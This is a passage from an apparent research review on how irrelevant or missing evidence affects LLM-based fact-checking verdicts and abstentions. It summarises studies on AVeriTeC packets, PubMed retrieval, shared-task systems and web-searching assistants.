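Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built evidence packets that look more like search results. They used 300 AVeriTeC claims, of which 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 had too little evidence to decide and 45 had conflicting evidence. Giving every claim the same verdict would score at most 35%.

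AVeriTeC's annotators recorded the evidence for each claim as questions with answers from web sources. The researchers added distractors to this evidence, using items the annotators had written for other claims. They chose the items that BM25 ranked as most similar to the claim, left out those whose own claim nearly repeated it, and shuffled the combined packet. Most packets held eight passages, at least two of them distractors.

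Four open models then acted as judges, each reading every packet once and returning one of the four verdicts. The table's two error columns were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| Judge | Correct | Needless "not enough information" | Decided, but wrong | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 60 | 50 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 113 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 103 | 38 | 2 |
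| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 176 | 22 | 3 |

The 27-billion-parameter judge got 30 fewer claims right than the 9-billion-parameter judge from the same family because it abstained needlessly almost twice as often. But it gave far fewer wrong verdicts, and when it decided, it was right 81% of the time, against 75% for the smaller judge. The "decided, but wrong" column includes decisions on undecidable claims, but these were a minority. The smaller judge made at most 12 of them, since it correctly abstained on 33 of the 45 undecidable claims.

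One claim said that two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The packet contained a report that "the pair" had each received that sentence, but it did not name them. The 9B judge marked the claim as supported and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27B and Gemma judges answered "not enough information" because nothing linked the names to the event. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, and the larger models applied that instruction more literally than the annotators applied their own standard. An abstention is "needless" only by the annotators' standard, and some fact-checkers would agree with the larger models.

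Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model, compressed every model to four bits and switched off written reasoning, so the result does not show that larger models make worse verifiers. They suggest that a prompt tuned for the larger model might close the gap, but they did not test one.

The order of the passages also affected verdicts. The researchers had the 9B judge read each packet five times, shuffling the passages each time, and took the majority verdict. The vote got 196 of the 300 claims right, 10 more than a single reading. It corrected 17 wrong verdicts and made 7 right ones wrong, so correctness changed on 8% of the claims. All five readings agreed on only 200 claims. A difference of a few points between two verifiers that each read a packet once may therefore be due only to passage order.

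The study includes no packets with only gold evidence, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 9B judge's 114 failures came from the distractors and how many from hard claims or ambiguous labels. The packets are also easier to read than web pages because each item is a short answer written by an annotator.

### Splitting the verdict among several roles

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a longer procedure called the Tribunal. Two roles, each a separate call to a language model, quote passages that bear on the claim, and one of them looks for counter-evidence. Software checks that the quotations exist. A third role, the auditor, then judges what each quotation shows without being told what it was quoted to show. Software derives the verdict from the findings that pass, and the Tribunal abstains if none does.

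With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal got 164 claims right, 22 fewer than the single judge. It abstained on 132 claims, and the judge was right on 63 of those. Its 166 decided verdicts were correct 78% of the time, close to the judge's 75%. The auditor's model largely determined the outcome. Two Tribunals with the same auditor model reached the same result on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models supplied the quotations.

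The software caused some of the abstentions. For the false claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the packet contained figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the judges refuted the claim, but all six versions of the Tribunal abstained. In one version, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but the code blocked the finding because the claim did not state the period the comparison covered.

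### The same model on retrieved pages

The group had earlier run the 9B judge on packets of eight passages retrieved from archived web pages, with two sets of 100 AVeriTeC claims. The judge got 50 and 39 right, while a system that always answered "refuted" would have got 66 and 60. Reordering the passages changed whether the verdict was correct for 10 claims in 100, about the same share as with the prepared packets.

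The totals are not comparable with the later 186 out of 300 because the mix of verdicts is different, but the undecidable claims allow a rough comparison. With retrieved pages, the judge correctly abstained on only 5 of 22 such claims. Only three of its calls failed, so at least 14 of the other 17 were unsupported verdicts. With prepared packets, it correctly abstained on 33 of 45. The retrieved sample is small and the claims are different, but the gap is consistent with the drop in correct abstentions that Pavlíček and colleagues found in their other study when they searched all of Wikipedia. Items borrowed from other claims probably lead a model to unsupported verdicts less often than real search results do.

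### When the evidence is missing

To test abstention directly, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the gold items and left only the look-alikes. The 9B judge still supported or refuted 43 of the 300 claims (14%), and the 27B judge did so for 21 (7%). The 9B Tribunal did so for 38, and a version with the 27B model as auditor did so for 25.

Pavlíček and colleagues do not treat these figures as error rates, because a passage written for one claim may happen to bear on another and so justify a decision, and because the model may know the answer from training. Their results suggest that at least one of these happened often. The annotators' verdict matched 27 of the 9B judge's 43 verdicts and 17 of the 27B judge's 21. Guesses would have matched far less often, since neither "supported" nor "refuted" was correct for more than 35% of the claims.

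A correct answer from memory is still a fault in a system meant to cite evidence, because a reader who checked the citation would find a passage that doesn't establish the verdict. It also breaks the prompt's instruction to use only the supplied material. However, the 9B judge's 16 disagreements with the annotators, about 5% of the claims, are a better guide to how many wrong labels this condition produced.

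In one clear case, the 9B Tribunal decided the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" without support. The packet included an item, written for an unrelated news story, which said that a statement came from a prank website called React 365. The item and the claim shared only the number 365. Both quoting roles used the item to refute the claim, the auditor accepted it, and the software issued the verdict. The item passed every automatic check because the quotation was genuine. Both single judges abstained on the same packet, as did the Tribunal with the larger auditor.

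Results also depend on how a test creates missing evidence. A packet may contain nothing on the subject, or it may contain relevant evidence that falls short, and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that this choice determines what a test can show about a verifier. The 9B judge abstained on 86% of the packets without gold items, but on only 73% of the claims whose annotated evidence fell short. For the 27B judge, the figures were 93% and 84%. The judges seem more likely to give a verdict when the evidence nearly settles a claim than when it is about something else.

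### Sufficient context

In related work on question answering, Joren and colleagues (2025) labelled retrieved context as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, regardless of whether a search engine would rate it as relevant. According to Pavlíček and colleagues' summary of the results, small models abstained or made mistakes even when the context was sufficient, while large models answered instead of abstaining when it was insufficient. Models were also often right without sufficient context because they remembered the answer.

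This suggests that, in fact-checking, small models tend to abstain needlessly and large ones to decide without support. In the experiment with prepared packets, however, the larger judge abstained more in both conditions. Pavlíček and colleagues warn against reading either pattern as a general effect of size. In their study, the models differed mainly in how readily they decided, and those that decided less often made fewer unsupported decisions but more needless abstentions. A test of abstention alone would therefore favour models that abstain often, while a test with ample evidence would favour models that rarely do.

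Atanasova and colleagues removed parts of valid evidence and tested whether verification models detected the omissions. How well the models did so depended on the kind of information removed. A verifier may therefore detect that a whole topic is absent but miss the absence of a date or place.

### Damaged articles and misleading posts

Some experiments alter the evidence instead of adding noise to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* tests two small models on fact-checking articles from which a language model had removed the verdicts. The researcher deleted sentences at random, deleted the ones most similar to the claim, changed details in those sentences, or replaced sentences with random ones in the same language. Each method affected 40% or 70% of the sentences concerned.

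On English claims, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% with the intact article, 56% after 40% of the sentences closest to the claim were deleted, and 22% after the same share of them were changed. Random replacement did the least harm. In German, it lowered the score from 71% to 67%, while random deletion lowered it to 49%.

That ordering is odd, because a replacement also removes a sentence. The scoring may partly explain it, since only "refuted" counted as correct. Perhaps a shortened article made the model answer "not enough evidence", while an article of normal length did not. The German score also corresponds to 134 of 190 claims, although only 109 were false, so it may largely measure how often the model said "refuted". If an edit makes the article agree with a false claim, a verifier that follows the evidence will support the claim, so the large loss from changed details is not purely a reading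 failure.

Zeng and colleagues tested stronger models on more natural noise, using political claims and Reddit posts they had collected. They gave eight models posts already linked to each claim and warned in the prompt that the posts might be unrelated or wrong. Accuracy fell from 74.5% without posts to 52.6% with them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 70.0% to 50.1% for DeepSeek R1, and from 63.7% to 51.9% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Half of the claims were true, so the scores with posts were close to those expected from random guessing. When given only posts labelled misleading, every model scored between 27% and 46%.

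The task allowed only "true" or "false" and counted any other reply as wrong, even if a model correctly said that a post didn't settle the claim. Some of the drop may therefore come from sensible abstentions. GPT-4's errors also defined the label "misleading", so part of the last result follows from that definition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with the labels was substantial and Gemini 1.5 Flash's was moderate, so errors specific to GPT-4 do not explain all of the result.

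On 64 of the claims, two people without special knowledge of politics did better with the posts than without them, and two experts did equally well either way. Four people are too few to establish how well readers in general would do, but at least some readers could avoid being misled by the posts.

### The strongest models

None of these experiments measures how much adding a distractor to gold evidence changes a frontier model's verdicts. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes near, testing how models up to GPT-4.1 use gold, conflicting and irrelevant context. However, only about 17 (0.4%) of its 4,302 fact-checking test samples have irrelevant context. On those, a model scores well by repeating the verdict it gave without context, whereas a fact-checker would want it to abstain.

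Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with the same prompt throughout. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, it scored 81.0% when given only the claim and 87.3% with gold evidence, a gain of four claims. On 55 social media claims about the climate, gold evidence raised its score from 69.1% to 70.9%, a gain of one claim. Because the scores with and without gold evidence were so close, these samples could reveal only a large benefit from evidence, though they could still reveal harm from noise.

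In a third condition, the researchers replaced the gold evidence with search results, and accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims fell to 38.1%. This change both removed the gold evidence and added noise, so the result does not show which caused the drop. The published scores also do not separate wrong decisions from abstentions, and "not enough evidence" would often be a reasonable answer when the search results are poor.

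The size of the distractor effect has therefore not been measured for the strongest models. Someone could measure it by running a frontier model twice on the packets that Pavlíček and colleagues built, once with the gold items alone and once with the look-alikes added, and counting each kind of failure separately.

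## Studies of whole pipelines and of deployed assistants

Tests that use prepared packets of evidence skip the search, so they leave out the passages that a real reranker lets through. In a whole-pipeline test, the system searches, reranks and judges as it would in use, and the researcher scores its verdicts. The evidence is more realistic, but a wrong verdict can come from any stage, and the score alone can't be used to tell which one.

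Researchers usually narrow down the cause by running the same verifier with the claim alone, with retrieved passages added, and with gold evidence added instead. If the verifier does better with gold evidence than with the claim alone, it can use evidence. If it also does better with retrieved passages than with the claim alone, the search provides some of that benefit, and if it does worse, the search is hurting it. As in the test of Claude Opus 4.8, this comparison cannot separate the effect of missing evidence from that of added noise.

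### Biomedical claims and a search of PubMed

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, applied this design to 1,752 health claims from five existing datasets: 974 from PUBHEALTH, 510 from HealthVer, 105 from PubMedQA, 90 from SciFact and 73 from HealthFC. PubMedQA and SciFact mostly concern findings in research papers. PUBHEALTH and HealthFC include public-health news and misinformation, which may need to be checked against a news report or an official guideline. The three verdicts are supported, contradicted and unaddressed (equivalent to "not enough information").

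The pipeline rewrote each claim as a query for PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, and fetched the matching titles and abstracts. BGE-M3, an open model from 2024, then reranked them, and the pipeline passed the top ones to the verifier. Deka and Singh stored the results once, so every verifier received the same passages.

The researchers tested two kinds of verifier that return only a verdict. The first were classifiers, three small models specialised in biomedical text, which they trained on labelled claims in three runs each. The second were general language models, tested in three runs. The table gives their average macro-F1.

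| Verifier | Claim only | Retrieved passages | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |
| Language models | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |

Gold evidence greatly improved the performance of both the classifiers and the language models. Retrieved passages lowered the classifiers' performance by more than gold evidence raised it, and gave the language models about 4% of the improvement they got from gold evidence.

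The classifiers also started with higher scores than the language models. Choosing among the three verdicts at random would score about 0.32 on this test set, and the language models barely beat that when they had only the claim. This is understandable, since nobody can tell from a claim alone whether the annotators' evidence addressed it. The classifiers could learn from 14,254 training claims which sorts of claim tend to get which verdict, so their scores had further to fall when passages were added.

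The gold condition may overstate what a perfect search could achieve. For some public-health claims, the reference evidence can be a fact-checker's own explanation, which may come close to stating the verdict. Also, 588 of the test claims share their exact evidence text with another part of the dataset, although removing such claims lowered the classifiers' claim-only score only to 0.529.

Most fact-checking systems have to show evidence as well as a verdict, so Deka and Singh also tested language models that write both. The average score of these models fell from 0.394 over 44 runs without search to 0.385 over 43 runs with it, though the two sets of runs covered slightly different models. Accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.423. Nearly half of the test claims are supported, and accuracy gives more weight to common verdicts, so the passages may have made the models more likely to answer "supported".

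The fairest comparisons use the prompts without worked examples, because the examples in the other prompts differed between the two conditions. Three models with 27 to 31 billion parameters lost between 0.008 and 0.057 in each of the six comparisons. Two models with about 2 billion parameters gained in three of four, though the smallest gain was 0.002. This is the opposite of the pattern in the question-answering experiments, where larger models lost less to a distractor. Larger models may know more medicine, and so have more correct verdicts that a useless abstract could change.

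### Measuring how much of the benefit survives

Macro-F1 changes only when a verdict changes. Deka and Singh therefore defined utility recovery, which uses the probability that a verifier gives to the correct verdict. For claim i, call this probability pᶜ with the claim alone, pᴿ with retrieved passages and pᴳ with gold evidence. H is the set of claims for which gold evidence raises the probability, and

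$$\text{UR}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\text{clip}\left(\frac{p_i^R-p_i^C}{p_i^G-p_i^C},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

The fraction is the gain from retrieved passages divided by the gain from gold evidence, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A value of 1 means the search recovered the whole benefit of gold evidence, 0 means it added nothing, and a negative value means it moved the verifier away from the correct verdict. Four invented claims illustrate the calculation.

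| Claim | Claim only | Retrieved | Gold | Fraction | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.20 / 0.40 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | −0.15 / 0.10 | −1.00 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | gold does not help | left out |

Utility recovery is the average of the three counted values, −0.25. Claim C affects this average most, although gold evidence would have added only 0.10 there. Summing the gains before dividing gives −0.05 / 0.90, or about −0.06. The measure excludes claim D, even though the passages did harm there. In the real data, gold evidence raised the probability of the correct verdict in 67% of cases, so the measure excludes the other third.

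Utility recovery was −0.11, −0.15 and −0.20 for the three classifiers. A variant that Deka and Singh call CW-UR was slightly positive for all three, at 0.08 to 0.14, so the negative sign depends partly on how one combines the claims. Across the nine classifier runs, utility recovery correlated only weakly with the change in macro-F1 (rank correlation 0.18).

Deka and Singh count the verdicts that change when a verifier is given the retrieved passages as well as the claim. They call it distraction when the verifier is right with the claim alone and wrong with the passages, and rescue when the reverse happens. The passages distracted each classifier on about 28% of all claims and rescued it on 13.5% to 15.5%.

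The classifiers were right on about 59% of claims before they saw any passage. The passages therefore made nearly half of their correct verdicts wrong and corrected a little over a third of the wrong ones. Drawing one of the three verdicts at random would also correct a third of the wrong ones, so the rescue rate is weak evidence that the classifiers found much of use in the abstracts. By the same reasoning, any disturbance, even one that carried no information, would distract a verifier more often than it rescued it, as long as the verifier was usually right to begin with.

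### Five sources, five different results

The results behind these averages differ widely between the sources of the claims. In the table, utility recovery, distraction and rescue are measured on the classifiers, and macro-F1 on the language models that return only a verdict. The last column gives the share of claims whose original source document was in the top ten search results, counting only claims whose source has a known PubMed entry.

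| Source | Utility recovery | Distraction | Rescue | Macro-F1, claim only | Macro-F1, retrieved | Source document found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.68 | 6% | 29% | 0.118 | 0.502 | 90% |
| SciFact | 0.44 | 11% | 21% | 0.291 | 0.486 | 0% |
| HealthVer | −0.03 | 28% | 16% | 0.453 | 0.408 | 6% |
| HealthFC | −0.22 | 39% | 22% | 0.335 | 0.471 | 0% |
| PUBHEALTH | −0.38 | 31% | 11% | 0.257 | 0.224 | 5% |

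The results on PubMedQA and PUBHEALTH fit a simple explanation: PubMed holds the evidence for PubMedQA's claims but not for all of PUBHEALTH's. For PubMedQA, the search nearly always ranked the abstract behind the claim first. PUBHEALTH includes claims that no biomedical abstract addresses, such as one that blamed a train crash involving members of the US Congress on a "Deep State" plot, but the search still goes to PubMed. One language model labeled that claim contradicted when it saw the claim alone and unaddressed when it saw the abstracts. The test counts this change as a distraction, although "unaddressed" accurately describes how the abstracts relate to the claim. The same model made a worse change on a claim about high blood pressure, weak immunity and the risk from COVID-19, going from unaddressed, which was correct, to supported.

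HealthFC is an exception. The passages distracted the classifiers on 39% of its claims, the highest rate of all, yet the language models improved from 0.335 to 0.471 with the same passages. The sample is only 73 claims, so the result may be partly due to chance. If it is not, it suggests that utility recovery depends on the verifier as well as the passages, and that passages with a negative value for one kind of verifier may still be useful to another. Deka and Singh warn that the measure may depend on the verifiers' calibration.

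SciFact is odd in a different way, because the passages helped even though the search never found the source document for any of its 90 claims. Deka and Singh point out that other abstracts on the same question can contain the same finding. The search did so well on PubMedQA that a rate of exactly zero might also mean the two collections number their documents differently. Either way, recall of the source document is a poor measure here of whether the passages were useful.

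The reranker's scores don't predict changes in accuracy any better. BGE-M3's average top score was second highest for HealthFC, where the classifiers lost a good deal of accuracy, and lower for SciFact, where they gained accuracy.

Deka and Singh then simulated a source router, which passes the abstracts to the verifier only for sources with positive utility recovery and otherwise shows it the claim alone. Macro-F1 rose to 0.567 for the classifiers and 0.381 for the language models, above both the claim-only and the always-search results. But they picked the sources using results on the same test claims rather than held-out data, so the gain shows what a router could reach if it already knew where the search helps. The router used the abstracts for just 195 claims, 11% of the total, and withheld them from the language models on HealthFC, where those models did better with them.

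Two biomedical students also rated 100 outputs, a sample weighted towards difficult cases. They agreed on whether the verdict was correct for 69 outputs and judged 13 of those verdicts correct. Among the outputs on which they agreed, those written with retrieved abstracts had the highest share of supported evidence but not the highest share of correct verdicts. The numbers are small, but search may improve the evidence a reader sees without improving the verdict.

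### Tracing each error back through the pipeline

Pavlíček and colleagues separated the causes differently. They saved the passages at each stage and, for each wrong verdict, checked where the annotators' evidence had dropped out.

The system first searched small collections that held only annotated evidence. With one search and one reranking, it gave the verifier complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It still got 62 of the 228 claims wrong. In 56 of those errors the verifier had the complete evidence, so better retrieval could not have fixed them.

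Some of the errors were not caused by misreading either. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The verifier concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but gave "supported" as its verdict. The software found no supporting passage behind that verdict and replaced it with "not enough information".

Another rule sent any claim containing a reporting verb for an extra check of who had said what. It fired on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it matched "states" as a verb. The check overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. Together, the rules cut correct verdicts on the 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65. To someone who saw only the verdicts, such errors would look as if noise had made the verifier too cautious.

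The researchers then ran the same claims against all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, against large archives of web pages. The system now made 90 errors on claims with evidence, which they sorted by the first point at which the evidence went missing:

| Where the evidence went missing | Errors |
|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search did not return it | 28 |
| Returned, but left out of the packet | 3 |
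| In the packet, but the verdict was wrong | 20 |
| No usable reply | 2 |

For AVeriTeC, "in the packet" means only that some passage from each cited page was included, which may not be the passage that matters. A missing page also does not prove that its absence caused a wrong verdict. The system was right on 38% of the 60 AVeriTeC claims with at least one cited page missing from the archive, and on 33% of the 39 claims with every page present.

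The Wikipedia results show most clearly that noise lowers accuracy by reducing correct abstentions. Moving from the small collections to the full one, which added some 20 million passages, lowered accuracy from 81% to 62% on the FEVER claims and from 74% to 57% on those from FEVER 2.0, a harder set that people wrote to fool fact-checking systems. The whole loss came from fewer correct abstentions on claims that Wikipedia cannot decide. On the 128 claims that it can decide, the number of correct verdicts was 101 with the small collections and 101 with the full one, even though 18 fewer packets contained complete evidence with the full one. Other passages or parametric knowledge must have made up for the missing evidence.

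An agent that chose its own searches did no better than the plain pipeline, although it made eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the plain pipeline 55.7%. The agent's packets held complete evidence for 233 of the 488 decidable claims, compared with 309 for the single search, although the agent was more often right to abstain.

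Small differences between pipelines may only reflect variation between runs. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the plain pipeline twice on the full collections, with the same settings and almost identical prompts, 32 of 293 verdicts changed.

### The 2025 AVeriTeC shared task

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which several teams built systems for the same test, a set of 1,000 new claims from 2024. The systems could use only open models, had to run on one graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, and were allowed an average of one minute per claim.

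The organisers gave each claim its own collection of web pages, with about 1,019 addresses on average, of which 593 yielded usable text. They built each collection from the annotators' sources and many Google searches, some of which were meant to bring in hard distractors. For these, a language model rewrote the claim with a similar entity, such as a different city, or asked about a different event involving the same people.

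They also contain better evidence than a live search would find. On 20 sample claims, searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6, and searching with questions from a language model found it for 9. The organisers' full procedure, which also used the annotators' questions and answers, found it for 19. For the competition, the organisers also added the gold documents.

As Yoon, Jung and colleagues explain in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a correct verdict earned a point only if the system's evidence scored above one half. A language model split the annotators' evidence into single facts and scored the system by how many of them its evidence covered. Irrelevant passages carried no penalty in this score, because the organisers did not want to penalise useful background. Noise could lower a team's result only by causing a wrong verdict or by taking up some of the ten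 evidence places that counted.

The table gives the score for each team, overall and by the annotators' verdict, in per cent.

| Team | Overall | Refuted | Supported | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 33.2 | 40 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| HUMANE | 27.1 | 35 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow Flash | 25.3 | 26 | 23 | 2 | 6 |
| FZIGOT | 24.4 | 29 | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| EFC | 20.5 | 27 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
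| Checkmate | 20.4 | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| OldJoe | 15.2 | 18 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

The winning system, described by Ullrich and Drchal (2025) in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, had no separate reranker. It searched with the claim itself, ranked the text by embedding vectors alone, and gave a 14-billion-parameter model a long prompt with as much of that text as the graphics card could hold. Three of the other six teams (Yellow Flash, EFC and Checkmate) first narrowed the collection with BM25 and then searched the rest with an embedding model, which is faster than searching the whole collection with the embedding model. The organisers' baseline took up to 5,000 sentences from BM25, reranked at most 500 of them, and scored 20.2%.

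This ranking is weak evidence about rerankers, because the teams differed in their verifiers, prompts and query methods as well as in their search, and nobody ran one system with and without a reranker. A score that rewards coverage without penalising noise also favours systems that return a lot of text. Checkmate and OldJoe, the two lowest-placed teams, returned the fewest documents, about five and four per claim.

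No team scored above 10% on claims with too little evidence or on claims with conflicting evidence. Teams had little reason to try, since the two classes made up 4.2% and 1.7% of the test set and 72% of the claims were refuted. Some teams stopped predicting these verdicts. EFC, the fastest system, instead assigned them based on the embedding similarity between the claim and its evidence, without using a language model, and scored zero on both classes. Low similarity may indicate that a collection has nothing on a topic, but these collections were full of pages chosen to look similar.

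The scores by verdict don't show whether a system misjudged the evidence or failed to find enough of it. A check by human raters, most of them members of the competing teams, helps tell the two apart. The raters read the evidence that a system had returned and chose a verdict from it without relying on the system's own. When they judged the evidence insufficient, the system had agreed in only 24% of cases and had supported or refuted the claim in 70%. The percentages imply only about 37 cases of insufficient evidence, so the 70% figure is rough, but it directly measures how often complete pipelines support or refute a claim without enough evidence. When the raters thought the evidence was sufficient to support or refute the claim, the systems agreed with them about 80% of the time.

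The raters also judged 79% of the evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, but found that 41% covered little or none of the annotators' evidence. The 41% is not an error rate, because evidence can differ from the annotators' and still be good, but it shows that on-topic evidence can be far from what people used to reach the verdict. Similar wording could also inflate the automatic score. In one case, the system's evidence scored highly even though it gave different numbers from the reference and contradicted it.

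### Irrelevant sentences within the right document

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested a much narrower pipeline. The search only had to pick five sentences from a document already known to be the right one, so the noise was the rest of that document. The 2,035 claims came from SciFact and CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical trials.

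Each sentence's score was a weighted sum of BM25 and embedding similarity. The chosen weighting put at least one gold sentence in the top five for 94.0% of the development claims, compared with 92.8% for BM25 alone and 93.4% for embeddings alone. So the choice of search method hardly mattered, and most of the variation in the results came from the verifier.

One verifier was a natural language inference model, which reads one sentence with the claim and gives probabilities that the sentence entails the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The researchers added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities over the five sentences, weighting each sentence by its relevance score, and compared the two totals:

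$$P_{\text{ent}}=\frac{S_{\text{ent}}}{S_{\text{ent}}+S_{\text{con}}}$$

The verdict was "support" if P was at least 0.52 and "contradict" if P was at most 0.48. The model abstained only when P fell between those values. The neutral probability was left out so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one decisive sentence.

That choice let irrelevant text determine verdicts. For one claim with too little evidence, 97% of the total probability was neutral. The remaining 3% leaned slightly towards entailment, which gave a P of 0.551 and a verdict of "support". Of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence, the model labelled 447 "support" and 531 "contradict". Its macro-F1 was 0.316, and its accuracy of 37% was worse than always abstaining. The researchers had selected this rule on 166 development claims that all had a decisive verdict, so the selection did not reward abstaining.

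Three small language models read the same five sentences together and did much better. Qwen3 8B reached a macro-F1 of 0.794, Llama 3.1 8B 0.720 and Mistral 7B 0.639. Qwen3 correctly abstained on 96% of the claims that lacked evidence, though it also abstained on a third of the supported ones. Its result contrasts sharply with that of the 9-billion-parameter model that Pavlíček and colleagues ran on all of Wikipedia. The reason may be that five sentences from one paper contain less text that resembles an answer than the best eight passages out of 20 million.

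To make the verdicts safer, the researchers accepted "support" or "contradict" only when the inference model and the language model agreed. Macro-F1 fell for all three language models, to 0.739 for Qwen3. The rule corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. The inference model was a poor check because it reacts to noise almost at random, although the verdicts on which it agreed with Qwen3 were right 91% of the time.

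The study has no claim-only or gold-evidence condition, so it cannot show how much the irrelevant sentences hurt the language models' performance. Also, every contradicted claim comes from SciFact and every claim without evidence comes from CliniFact, so a difference between verdicts may reflect a difference between datasets.

### Assistants that search the web

Users of a commercial assistant do not choose its search engine, its reranker or the number of passages it reads, and usually cannot see them. In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such assistants as a user would, with web search on, by typing queries by hand into ChatGPT (running GPT-4o or GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

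In one task, the assistant had to say whether scientific papers supported given claims. Each query listed 3, 5 or 10 claims, each with a link to a paper, so the assistant had little searching to do. A query counted as failed if any verdict was wrong or missing. Wu and colleagues then repeated the three-claim queries through the API and supplied the full text of the papers.

| Model | Web, 3 pairs | Web, 5 pairs | Web, 10 pairs | API with full text, 3 pairs |
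|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 23% | 63% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 45% | 72% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 21% | 54% | 3% |

The failure rates are for whole queries, so they are higher than the rates for single claims. If errors on the pairs were independent, failure rates of 12% and 18% for three pairs would mean errors on about 4% and 6% of pairs. For ten pairs, the same calculation gives 7% to 12%. The assistants therefore made more errors per claim as the queries got longer, and the stricter scoring explains only part of the rise in failures.

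Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between the web interface and the API. ChatGPT's list of sources showed that it fetched several times as many pages as the user had asked for whenever a query triggered a search, and the extra pages could conflict with the paper in question. The assistants also seemed to read the abstract first and stop there if it looked sufficient, so they missed points later in the paper.

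The first reason is noise and the second is missing evidence. The API test removed both by supplying the whole paper without a search. It may also have dropped settings that the companies use to speed up answers in their products. The gap of 11 to 15 points therefore reflects every difference between the bare model and the product, and these figures don't isolate the effect of irrelevant pages.

The effect of the extra pages is clearer in another of their tasks, where the assistants had to copy items from a named paper, such as the caption of a table. Some of the captions they returned were not in the paper, and Wu and colleagues traced them to other pages, including a blog post that paraphrased the caption. In fact-checking terms, the blog post is a distractor that has the same subject as the right source and nearly the same wording.

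The cause of an error is sometimes harder to find. When asked about the conference version of a famous paper, "Attention Is All You Need", GPT-5 reported four tables and quoted a caption for the fourth, but that version has only three. The caption probably comes from another version of the paper, which GPT-5 may have retrieved or memorized, and the answer doesn't show which. Wu and colleagues think memorization is more likely, since the models kept giving such answers for well-known papers even when the retrieved text contradicted them.

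The assistants also reacted differently to conflicting pages. When asked for reference entries for ten papers, GPT-5 usually returned fewer than ten, while Gemini always returned ten but invented some of the details. In a fact-checker, GPT-5's behavior would lead to needless abstentions and Gemini's to wrong decisions.

Wu and colleagues separated the causes a little further by building their own agents through the API for the copying task. With these agents, GPT-5 got 88% to 92% of the papers right, against 27% in the web interface, and GPT-4o got 39% to 51%. Letting the agents fetch whole pages instead of using OpenAI's built-in search added 13 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5 for GPT-5. Both the model and the depth of its reading mattered, and the better model depended less on the search tool. The agents took three to five times as long to answer, which may be why the companies do not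 offer them by default.

Audits that look only at sourcing tell us less about causes. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers cited by Wu and colleagues, found that between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and that the problem persisted in GPT-4o with web search. Audits of deployed assistants rarely separate noisy retrieval from poor reading, because the auditor sees the question, the answer and the links, but not the passages that the assistant gave to its model. When a linked page does not support a sentence, the search may have returned a useless page, the model may have misread a good one, or the model may have answered from memory and attached a link afterwards.

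An auditor could narrow down the causes of an assistant's errors without the company's help by asking each question again through the API, with search off and the cited pages supplied in full. Errors that remained would suggest that the model misread the pages or that the pages lack the answer. If an error disappeared, the likely cause would be the other pages in the original prompt, or text from the cited pages that the assistant had never fetched.

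## Experiments on correcting text with retrieved evidence

If a fact-checking system corrects text as well as giving verdicts, a wrong verdict can produce a new false sentence, which readers may trust more than the original because it comes with a source.

### From a verdict to a rewritten sentence

*FactCorrector* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which a critic model assesses a text and a second model, the corrector, rewrites it using the critic's feedback. In fact-checking, the critic is the verifier, which flags the statements it judges false. The system then passes each flagged statement to the corrector with the evidence.

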